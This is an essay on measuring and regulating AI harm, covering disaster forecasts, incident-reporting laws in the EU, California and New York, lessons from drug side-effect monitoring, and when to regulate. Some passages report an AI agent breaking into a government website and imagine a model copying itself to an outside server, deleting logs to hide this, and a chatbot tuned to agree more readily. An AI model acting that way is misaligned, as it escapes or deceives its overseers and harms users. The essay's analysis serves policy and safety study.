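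Terrorism may be the best comparison for deaths. Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Gleditsch (2007) found an α of about 1.4 for terrorist attacks. If AI disasters followed the same curve, the many smaller ones would eventually kill more people together than the worst one. But a future AI could do things that no past attacker or accident could, so the harm it causes might not follow any curve that fits past events.

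The model also has an upper limit, because no event can kill more people than are alive. This makes the true average finite even when α is below 1. But the limit is so far above any death toll in the record that it doesn't make the record more informative.

### What forecasters expect

Since past incidents can't show how bad the worst one will be, researchers have asked people to guess. The most recent large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, before the public knew of the break-ins. It surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Metaculus and Manifold, a betting site that uses play money, have asked similar questions. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million of damage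 and excludes damage that accumulates over several events.

| Event | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute) | May to June 2026 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| AI malfunction with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032 (Metaculus) | About October 2025 | 80% |
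| AI malfunction with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032 (Metaculus) | About October 2025 | 40% |
| AI incident with $1 billion in damage or 100 deaths by the end of 2030 (Manifold) | Late 2025 | 71% |

Forecasters seem to agree that a large AI disaster is likely in the next few decades, but they disagree about how soon. In the survey, both experts and superforecasters gave a one in four chance that such a disaster, if it happened by 2050, would come by 2031. The experts put the chance of a disaster by 2050 at 62 percent, which implies roughly a 16 percent chance by 2031.

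Metaculus gave a 40 percent chance, over about the same period, to a malfunction that kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion. Any such malfunction would also meet the survey's lower threshold, so the Metaculus forecast implies at least a 40 percent chance of meeting that threshold. Differences in wording can't easily explain the gap between the survey and Metaculus. The Metaculus forecast had also risen quickly from 25 percent in October 2024, when Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, cited it.

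The two Metaculus forecasts imply an α well below 1. If disasters strike independently, an 80 percent chance of at least one means that forecasters expect 1.6 on average, and a 40 percent chance means they expect 0.5. So they expect the larger kind about a third as often as the smaller kind. The larger kind has to kill ten times as many people, which gives an α of about 0.5, or do 200 times as much damage in dollars, which gives about 0.2. These values reflect what forecasters believe, and forecasters have no better record of AI disasters to work from than anyone else.

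Forecasters in the survey most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They thought transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon were less likely. An infrastructure failure would fit Wooldridge's warning quite well, though 50 deaths might not be enough to make it a Hindenburg.

Another survey's results sound more alarming, but they partly measure dispersed harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if nobody took new precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

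"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The losses didn't have to come from a single event. One panelist complained that 200 graphic designers who each lose a year's pay of $50,000 already exceed the $1 million threshold for a lower level of harm, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. Two million such workers would lose $100 billion in a year. If AI had caused all of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, which is unlikely, and each paid $50,000, the losses would reach $100 billion in 16 months.

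The thresholds also differ greatly in seriousness. The US transport department values a life at $14.2 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to about 7,000 deaths, far fewer than a million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match and that experts may have had different ones in mind. So the survey shows that experts expect serious harm from AI, but not whether they expect it to be dispersed or sudden.

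### Most events and most harm

The claim that most AI harm will be dispersed can mean that dispersed harm is the most likely outcome, or that it makes up most of the expected total, which weights each outcome by its probability. One can be true without the other. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, which does not measure how bad the worst outcomes are.

In a small Manifold market, *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, traders forecast how much harm an AI system would do within any three-day period by 2027, counting a billion dollars as equal to a thousand deaths. They gave a 64 percent chance to the lowest range, up to 100 deaths or $100 million, and only 5 percent to the highest, above 100,000 deaths or $100 billion. Yet the market's average was 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. The lower ranges can account for at most about 6,000 of those deaths,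 so at least 95 percent of the expected harm comes from the top one. The market had only three traders, so its numbers are weak evidence, but any forecast with a long tail puts most of the expected harm in unlikely disasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey provides better estimates for a much worse event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly. A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, so even a 1 percent chance means at least 8.2 million expected deaths. Dispersed harm would have to kill about 340,000 people a year until 2050 to match that, a little under a third of current road deaths worldwide. To match the 5 percent chance, it would have to kill about 1.7 million a year, well above current road deaths.

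On the slow forecast, then, there is a 99 percent chance that no such catastrophe happens by 2050. In most of those futures, dispersed harm might well be the larger part of what AI does. But unless it kills on something approaching the scale of traffic, the remaining 1 percent contributes more to the expected number of deaths. The first premise of the argument about AI could be a good prediction and still be a bad guide to where the danger lies. (The survey gave the deaths five years to happen, so even this catastrophe needn't be sudden.)

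The comparison is less lopsided when harm is measured in money. The same experts expect cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The extra $24 billion a year would mostly be spread across frauds against unconnected people. A single $100 billion disaster would equal about four years of these extra losses.

All of this depends on the 1 percent and the 5 percent, and forecasters disagree widely about such numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together people concerned about AI and sceptics. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. If such a catastrophe killed all eight billion people, the first number would mean an average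 of 1.6 billion deaths and the second about 9.6 million.

After astronomers measured the path of Narayanan and Kapoor's asteroid more carefully, people stopped using the 2 percent estimate to calculate expected deaths. If the risk from misaligned AI is similar, research into how these systems behave could greatly raise or lower the estimate, and we would learn more from it than from another thousand minor incidents.

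## What AI incident reporting counts and what it misses

Measuring how often AI does harm depends on someone recording the incidents. Until recently no law required this, but the EU, California and New York have now passed laws that make some AI companies report incidents to a government. Each law is built around particular events, which works fairly well for a power failure but badly for a small rise in self-harm among millions of people.

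### Triggers and deadlines

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. They have to report any "serious incident", a term that Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare with its equivalents elsewhere. It means an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

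- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 puts a separate reporting duty on companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice sets the reporting deadlines and also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying its own weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) to an outside computer.

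California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 calculations to train. New York copied California's list of "critical safety incidents". Developers must report deaths or injuries that result from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, or from the developer losing control of the model, as well as harm from a "catastrophic risk". Finally, even if no one is injured, they must report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

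Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a risk counts as catastrophic only if the harm passes SB 53's threshold (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) in "a single incident". The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

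| Rule | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73 | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | Applies on paper, with little to apply to |
| EU Article 55 | Under the voluntary code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for cybersecurity breaches | In force |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
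| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

Lawyers disagree about when the reporting duty in the first row begins. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of its rules on high-risk AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the rules due for delay. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists August 2, 2026 as the duty's start date for AI in those products.

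The final text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), partly supports both readings. It postpones the section that defines which systems are high-risk but not Article 73, whose duty on providers of high-risk systems means little without that definition. Systems already on sale before the new dates are also exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore argue that it has nothing to report now, and could keep arguing this about its older products for years.

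Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation. The law counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a first fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the company concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened, so a company can be slow to check its own records without missing the deadline. OpenAI took 54 days to record its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare website, and none of those days would have counted toward a deadline of this kind.

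### Three invented cases

Researchers also use two other definitions, neither of which obliges anyone to report incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which AI leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that the OECD calls an event a hazard if such harm could plausibly follow but hasn't. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system.

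An electricity company lets an AI agent, which runs on a frontier model, manage its network. The agent misreads a sensor and cuts power to 200,000 homes for six hours. Two people who depend on breathing machines die.

Article 73 would require a report within ten days because of the deaths. The two-day deadline probably wouldn't apply, since it requires an irreversible disruption and the power came back. But if other EU law already makes the provider file equivalent reports, the AI Act only requires it to report breaches of fundamental rights (European Union, 2024). The provider might then report the power cut to another regulator as an ordinary failure, leaving it out of the AI statistics.

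In California and New York, whether an AI mistake that kills two people must be reported depends on whether it counts as "loss of control", a phrase that New York's law doesn't define. Two deaths are far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk.

Suppose a company is testing an unreleased frontier model. The model finds a flaw in the test environment and starts copying itself to an outside server, but an engineer cuts the connection in time.

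Article 73 doesn't apply, because nobody was harmed and the model isn't on the market. The American laws require a report only if the model deceived its developer, so the company can stay silent if the model simply used the flaw. If the model also deleted log entries to hide what it was doing, the company may have to report it, but only if the company decides that catastrophic risk materially increased. New York also requires large developers to submit a quarterly summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the attempt might appear there. The OECD would class the attempt as a hazard. The AI Incident Database would accept it if anyone outside the company heard about it.

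Pilots can report such near misses to NASA, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

A company with 50 million users updates its chatbot to agree with people slightly more readily. The number of users who go to hospital for self-harm each year then rises from 200 to 204 per 100,000, or from 100,000 to 102,000 in total. The update therefore injures about 2,000 people a year.

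The update caused 2,000 of the 102,000 visits, which is forty times the number of injuries in the American threshold. But those visits don't come from a single incident, and encouraging despair isn't among the three kinds of conduct. In the EU, an ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system. Even if it were, Article 73 requires a report only when the company finds a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If nothing distinguishes the 2,000 patients from the rest, the likelihood that the update caused any one visit is about 2 percent, so the company could examine every case honestly and find nothing to report.

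| | Power cut | Escape attempt | Chatbot and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73, once the high-risk rules apply | Yes, unless another EU reporting law takes over | No | Almost certainly not |
| California and New York | Only if the mistake counts as loss of control | Only if the model used deception and catastrophic risk rose | No |
| OECD definition | Incident | Hazard | Incident |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Yes, if it becomes public | Only cases that reach the news |

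Only the OECD's wording clearly covers the chatbot, because a "circumstance" can last for years. But the OECD's own incident monitor relies on news reports, and no newspaper will report a rise from 200 to 204 unless somebody measures it.

Article 73 has one provision for harm to many people at once. Companies must also report "widespread infringements", which are unlawful practices that harm people's collective interests in several EU countries (European Commission, 2025). This might cover an AI system that illegally rejects older job applicants across Europe, but it wouldn't cover the chatbot, because agreeing with people is legal.

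### What the databases contain

The AI Incident Database had collected more than 1,200 incidents in the five years to October 2025, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025). Hoffmann warns that the database contains too many attention-grabbing cases because it relies on journalists. She says it rarely includes other harms, such as the effects of AI companions on human relationships and of overreliance on AI in education.

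*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of child-related incidents, shows how strongly this shapes the results. Of its 1,331 cases, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC collection and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two researchers independently coded each case from the reports for the harm to the child, the wider harm to society and the main thing that went wrong, then settled their disagreements.

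The researchers first measured how well they agreed on a random sample of 150 cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement was 0.73 on types of harm and 0.67 on causes. The usual standard for firm conclusions is 0.80, so the findings are provisional, especially those about causes.

Sexualisation and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 cases, a third of the total, and addiction or compulsive use for 79. The coding scheme also had categories for desensitisation and for loss of trust in public information, but no cases fell into either. The study doesn't conclude that such harms are rare, since its method under-counts slow ones.

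These databases understate the scale of even the harm they capture best. UNICEF's survey found 1.2 million child victims of sexual deepfakes, and a reader couldn't infer that scale from 447 entries, even knowing that one entry can cover many children.

The study recommends that mandatory reports include the child's age band and whether the child was using the AI system or only appeared in its output. The second detail matters because parental controls on an app don't protect a girl whose classmate used it to make a fake picture of her.

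### One fault and 40,000 victims

Suppose a tax chatbot on the websites of 300 accounting firms gives 40,000 people the same wrong deadline, and each pays a $90 fine. This could count as one incident, 300 or 40,000. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases as an unsolved problem, both for repeated failures and for harm that one model spreads over many people.

All three numbers are useful. Engineers need to know that there is one fault to fix, a regulator needs to warn 300 firms, and the 40,000 fines add up to $3.6 million. A reporting form could have a separate field for each number, so nobody would have to decide which one is correct.

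The EU's draft guidance lets companies group similar incidents in one report if they file it by the deadline for the earliest incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the definition of a serious incident does not require companies to add up small losses that would be serious in total.

The number of AI incidents can change greatly depending on what is counted as one. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, then used a language model to estimate how many instances of harm those entries covered. The estimate was between 10,014 and 110,025, almost all from two entries that summarised a large problem. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching records, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

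### Lessons from drug side effects

Drug regulators have dealt with scattered victims since thalidomide. Britain began collecting reports of suspected side effects in 1964, and the FDA keeps a similar database in the United States. Doctors and patients can report side effects, and manufacturers must report serious ones that the label doesn't mention within 15 days. None of them has to show that the drug caused the harm. A doctor who sees one patient usually can't tell, so analysts who can see thousands of reports look into that question instead.

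The analysts look for side effects that make up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. Suppose regulators did this for chatbots and received the following:

| | Reports of self-harm | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 40 | 1,000 | 4 percent |
| All other chatbots | 200 | 20,000 | 1 percent |

Dividing 4 by 1 gives a **proportional reporting ratio** of 4. Under a common rule, a ratio of at least 2 counts as a signal if there are at least three cases and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Chatbot A easily meets these conditions. The method is easy to use because it doesn't require knowing the number of users.

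This method also has well-known faults. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94 percent of drug side effects were never reported to a regulator. Publicity distorts the ratio. If a lawsuit against Chatbot A leads 60 more people to report old cases, its ratio rises to more than 9 although the chatbot hasn't changed. And if every chatbot encourages self-harm equally, each has a ratio of 1 and none stands out.

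The method works best for harms that are otherwise rare. Thalidomide caused limb defects that doctors rarely saw, so a few cases were enough to raise suspicion. The painkiller Vioxx, sold from 1999 to 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common among older people. A doctor had little reason to blame the drug when a 70-year-old patient had one. Randomised trials revealed the danger. The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx after one trial found about twice as many cardiovascular problems among people taking it as among those taking a placebo. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

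The hypothetical chatbot is much more like Vioxx than thalidomide. Self-harm is common, and the update raises it by only 2 percent, a far smaller increase than Vioxx caused. A database of suspected side effects would very probably miss the increase.

After Vioxx, Congress told the FDA to rely less on people sending in reports. The agency now also searches insurance claims and medical records, comparing patients who take one drug with similar patients who take another. This can't yet work for chatbots, because medical records show what a doctor prescribed but not whether the patient uses a chatbot.

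### Crash reports and sentinel clinics

In 2021, NHTSA issued a standing order covering cars that drive themselves or help the driver. Companies must report certain crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whoever was at fault, so reporting doesn't depend on settling the cause. Since a change in 2025, they have had five days to report the most serious crashes.

NHTSA warns that the crash reports can't show which company is safest. The order doesn't require companies to report miles driven, and a company with more cars will tend to have more crashes. Manufacturers whose cars send back data automatically also look worse than those whose cars don't, because a company can report only the crashes it knows about.

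That last problem would be far worse for chatbots. A car's sensors usually register a crash, but a chatbot company rarely learns that a user went to hospital. Even if it did, a rule requiring a report whenever a recent user went to hospital could produce about 102,000 reports a year in the invented case, compared with 100,000 without the update. The reports would be useful only once someone turned them into a rate and compared it with a baseline.

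**Sentinel clinics** offer a cheaper way to get a rate. For influenza, a selected group of American clinics reports each week how many patients they saw and how many had flu-like symptoms, so nobody has to count every case in the country. A similar network of emergency departments could ask patients who had harmed themselves whether they had discussed it with a chatbot, which one, and what it said. For comparison, the departments could ask both these patients and patients with broken arms about their general chatbot use.

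Suppose 10 percent of 2,000 self-harm patients turned out to be heavy users of companion chatbots, compared with 8 percent of 2,000 others. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 percent of the time. But despair may have led people to the chatbots, so the gap would justify an investigation without showing that chatbots caused the harm. The clinics would also miss people who never went to hospital and patients who didn't want to answer. Their main advantage is that they don't depend on a company to notice the harm. Even engineers' own monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

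### What a rate report would need

From July 2027, SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, will require companies to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, whether or not there has been an incident. They must say how many times they referred users to a crisis service and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. If one company made 50,000 referrals and another made 5,000, the first may have more suicidal users, more users overall, or better detection. A broken detector would also produce a low number.

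Readers need a denominator to interpret such figures. The report should give the number of users, the number of conversations, and the number of conversations in which someone appeared to be in crisis. Dividing referrals by crisis conversations would show how often the chatbot offered help when it should have.

The report also needs a comparison group, which companies can create easily because they already test new versions on some of their users. Suppose a company randomly assigns users to an old or a new version, and clinicians grade 5,000 crisis conversations from each without knowing which version they are reading. They find inadequate replies in 400 of the old version's conversations (8 percent) and 475 of the new version's (9.5 percent). Chance would produce a gap this big less than 1 percent of the time. If the chatbot has 600,000 crisis conversations a quarter, the new version would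 give inadequate replies in about 9,000 more of them than the old one.

No incident law would have required anyone to report those replies. The grading measures only bad replies, so it can't be used to work out how many people the new version hurt. It also can't detect a flaw that both versions share. But the company would learn of the change within weeks, long before anyone could see it in hospital figures.

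Definitions have to stay the same from one report to the next. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a fixed question format that states who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. If definitions change, a company's figures can improve even when its product hasn't. Suppose it finds 8,000 inadequate replies in 100,000 crisis conversations, then adopts a more sensitive detector that adds 30,000 milder conversations with 600 inadequate replies. The rate falls from 8 percent to 6.6 percent although the chatbot is the same. Running both detectors on the same conversations for one quarter would reveal that the drop came from the new detector.

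Outsiders need access to the data, as Krewski's team had when it rechecked the Six Cities study. An auditor should choose which conversations to grade, because a company that chooses its own sample can leave out the bad ones. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep detailed records, such as an agent's activity logs, and give them to investigators on request. Public databases rarely include these records.

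Existing laws give the public little access to incident reports. New York exempts them from its freedom of information law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2028. In the EU, reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues say nobody is required to combine or publish them.

Governments could add rate reports without passing new laws. The EU already requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring, including a template, by September 2027. New York's regulator may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

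Rate reports would be much less useful for crime. A chatbot company can count its conversations, but fraudsters don't disclose how many people they tried to cheat. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they couldn't tell whether the harm per attempt was rising or falling.

### Privacy, cost and false alarms

The grading exercise above requires strangers to read 10,000 conversations with people in crisis. Removing names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers have recovered sensitive information from data that was supposed to be anonymous. The graders could work inside the company's systems and publish only totals. Some users might still stop confiding in the chatbot if they knew about the grading, and a few of them may have nobody else. Linking chat records to hospital records would reveal more about injuries but intrude much further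 on users' privacy. Sentinel clinics can ask for consent first, which is a good reason to try them before linking records.

Grading 10,000 conversations at five minutes each takes about 830 hours. If clinicians charge $100 an hour, that costs $83,000 a quarter. A company with 50 million users could easily afford this, but a start-up with three employees couldn't, so the duty should depend on company size.

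The number of users would be a better measure of size than computing power, which California and New York use. Hoffmann found that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a model is. A simple companion app with 20 million teenage users could do a lot of dispersed harm while staying far below the threshold of 10^26 calculations.

False alarms would be common. Suppose a regulator runs 10,000 tests every quarter, checking 500 products for 20 kinds of harm, and 20 of those tests involve a real problem. If the tests detect 80 percent of real problems, the regulator finds 16. If they also wrongly flag 1 percent of the other 9,980 cases, that adds about 100 false alarms, so only 14 percent of the alarms are real. A regulator that acted on every alarm immediately would mostly punish harmless products, so it should first repeat each flagged test on new data. Each false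 alarm has only a 1 percent chance of appearing again, so about one would remain alongside roughly 13 real problems.

Even a correct warning can cause harm if people misunderstand it. In October 1995 British officials warned that some contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. Many women stopped taking the pill, and by one estimate England and Wales had 13,000 more abortions the following year. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. A regulator that finds a 2 percent rise in self-harm among a chatbot's users should also publish the two rates, such as 200 and 204 in 100,000, so people can see how small the risk is to each of them.

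## Whether safety rules should wait for a disaster

Even with better reports of AI harm, governments would still have to decide when to act. They could wait until AI has done serious damage and then regulate whatever caused it. They could impose strict rules now. Or they could prepare now, by collecting information, hiring experts and drafting laws, and impose strict rules only if an agreed warning sign appears. The best choice depends largely on the pattern the harm will follow.

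### Waiting for serious harm

Waiting to make safety rules works well if the first serious harm is visible, limited and reversible. Until then, existing laws and voluntary standards would govern AI, an approach that the libertarian writer Adam Thierer and others call "permissionless innovation". *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) rejects this approach for very powerful AI but agrees that governments have often regulated new technologies badly.

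Rules against sudden disasters can increase dispersed harm if they push people towards something that kills less visibly. Nuclear power may be an example. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, puts Chernobyl's eventual death toll at about 4,000, and deaths from American coal power at 13,200 in 2010 alone. By those figures, three Chernobyls would have killed fewer people than American coal power did that year, though the comparison leaves out the evacuated towns.

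Dispersed harm may never produce the disaster that a government is waiting for. Until there are rules, lawsuits are supposed to discourage harm, because companies and their insurers want to avoid paying damages. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurance relies on liability law, and so struggles with diffuse harms and harms whose cause nobody can trace. The 2,000 extra self-harm patients in the invented chatbot case, for example, could not prove their claims.

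Waiting also works only if later rules can still fix the problem, as they did with car exhaust. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterward. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts such cases as successes only where the environment can withstand the damage in the meantime without collapsing. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the harm from delay often multiplies in closely connected systems, while the burden of acting early tends to grow steadily. If the number of systems affected by a fault doubles every month, one in January becomes 64 by July.

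### Acting now and Collingridge's dilemma

The case for acting now is strongest if the first disaster could be too large to recover from. Regulators of nuclear plants and airliners couldn't calculate the risk of rare accidents well, but still required several layers of protection. *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits this approach with much of both industries' good safety records. The approach was practical partly because a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the equipment.

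Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, but the cost of matching a model's abilities soon falls. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If governments wait for a disaster before making safety rules, they will have more developers to supervise.

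The best-known objection to early rules comes from David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology. **Collingridge's dilemma** is that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. He wrote in 1980 that by the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In his example, people in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but they couldn't have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol (Croy 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

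Early rules can therefore target the wrong thing. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and Winter and Bullock say personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of the model it was built on apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's threshold would have taken a new bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that policymakers be able to change both the measure a threshold uses and its value.

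*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct easily. One way is to rely on many small units instead of a few large ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 hospitals, a rule could stop any one AI model from checking prescriptions in more than a fifth of them.

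Croy objects that such flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much is worth buying. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. But he also thinks Collingridge exaggerated how little people know, because most new technologies resemble older ones. The effects of electric cars were much easier to predict in 1990 than the effects of cars were in 1908.

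*Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that environmental regulators had more trouble when a product did harm in a new way, as with smog from car exhaust, than when only the product was new. By that test, governments can already write sensible rules on fraud and hacking done with AI, because these do harm in familiar ways. Emotional attachment to chatbots, or an AI that deceives its developer, is harder to regulate in advance.

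### Preparing now and acting later

Winter and Bullock call their proposal **radical optionality**. They assume that AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. They also assume that governments will eventually have to regulate it, and that learning to do this well takes years. So they want governments to avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily on preparing. Governments would collect confidential reports from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, test models, improve security against theft and hire more experts.

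They would accept almost any cost to taxpayers, since they think even a 5 percent chance that a measure helps justifies the expense. The burden on companies would be small. They say a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

Legislators can also write strict rules in advance that take effect only when a stated condition is met. A law might require independent testing of all advanced models once any model has broken into a real company's computer systems without human help.

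Winter and Bullock consider the worry that a government with new powers will look for excuses to use them. They reply that their measures mostly provide information, and they deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, which a government could use against its opponents. This makes the plan safer but weaker. Information alone didn't make the FAA act before the Potomac collision, whereas existing export controls let the US government stop Anthropic's models. Preparing for disasters probably requires some standing power to act, or at least a duty to decide, like the EPA's duty to review its air limits.

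Bernardi and colleagues would also prepare the rest of society. They call this **societal adaptation**, which means reducing the harm AI does without changing which AI systems exist or who can use them. Suppose criminals use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away passwords. The company can hide staff contact details to make the attempt harder, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can also train staff to make the attempt less likely to succeed (defence), and keep some false documents among the real ones to limit the damage if it does succeed (remedy). Society would keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they worked.

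Adaptation suits dispersed harm because it doesn't require proving which company is to blame, and it still helps when thousands of people have the same model. It looks weaker against a loss of control. Among other remedies, Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, which assumes that people are still able to remove them. Adaptation can also be slow, as it was with smoking.

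### Whether a disaster is necessary or enough

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the chief executive of a leading AI company told him that governments won't step in until there is "a Chernobyl-scale disaster". According to Gardels in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the executive saw such a disaster as the best case, because without it a bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe might come later. This is a second-hand account of one person's guess. Chernobyl is also a discouraging precedent, since the two conventions that quickly followed it did nothing to make reactors safer.

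Elmore (2025), founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* that a disaster wouldn't be enough to bring about safety rules. She imagines an AI that runs intensive care machines and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest. She thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. The writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on her essay, says that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because people can disagree about whether the same event is a warning or an easily fixed bug.

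A limited disaster might even make companies hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build AI as capable as people, in which the winner takes nearly everything. A catastrophe would hurt every company, whichever one caused it, so fear of it gives no company a reason to let a rival win. If each company thinks its own AI is safer than its rivals', a frightening accident gives it another reason to win the race. In the model, a disaster slows the race only if it changes what companies stand to gain or lose, for example by leading to new liability rules. OpenAI paused some of its work after the break-ins, which is weak evidence against this prediction.

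Some campaigners think safety rules don't need to wait for a disaster. They argue that AI could kill politicians along with everyone else, so politicians who understand this will treat it like the threat of war. Governments did take nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one, but they responded by building them. The car safety act, the ozone treaty and the first limit on fine particles are better evidence, because none of them had to wait for a mass-casualty disaster. All three followed years of work by researchers or campaigners, and Elmore thinks a warning shot requires such work too.

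### A law written in haste

Governments that wait for a disaster may have to write the law in weeks. In May 1991 a pit bull terrier badly injured a six-year-old girl in Bradford, England. The Dangerous Dogs Bill went through all its stages in the House of Commons in one day in June and became law in July. It banned the breeding and sale of pit bulls and a few other types of fighting dog.

Klaassen, Buckley and Esmail (1996) compared animal bites treated at one British emergency department before the law and two years after it. Dog bites had not become less common, and the banned types had caused few of them even before the law. Parliament softened the law in 1997 by letting courts spare illegally kept dogs that weren't dangerous.

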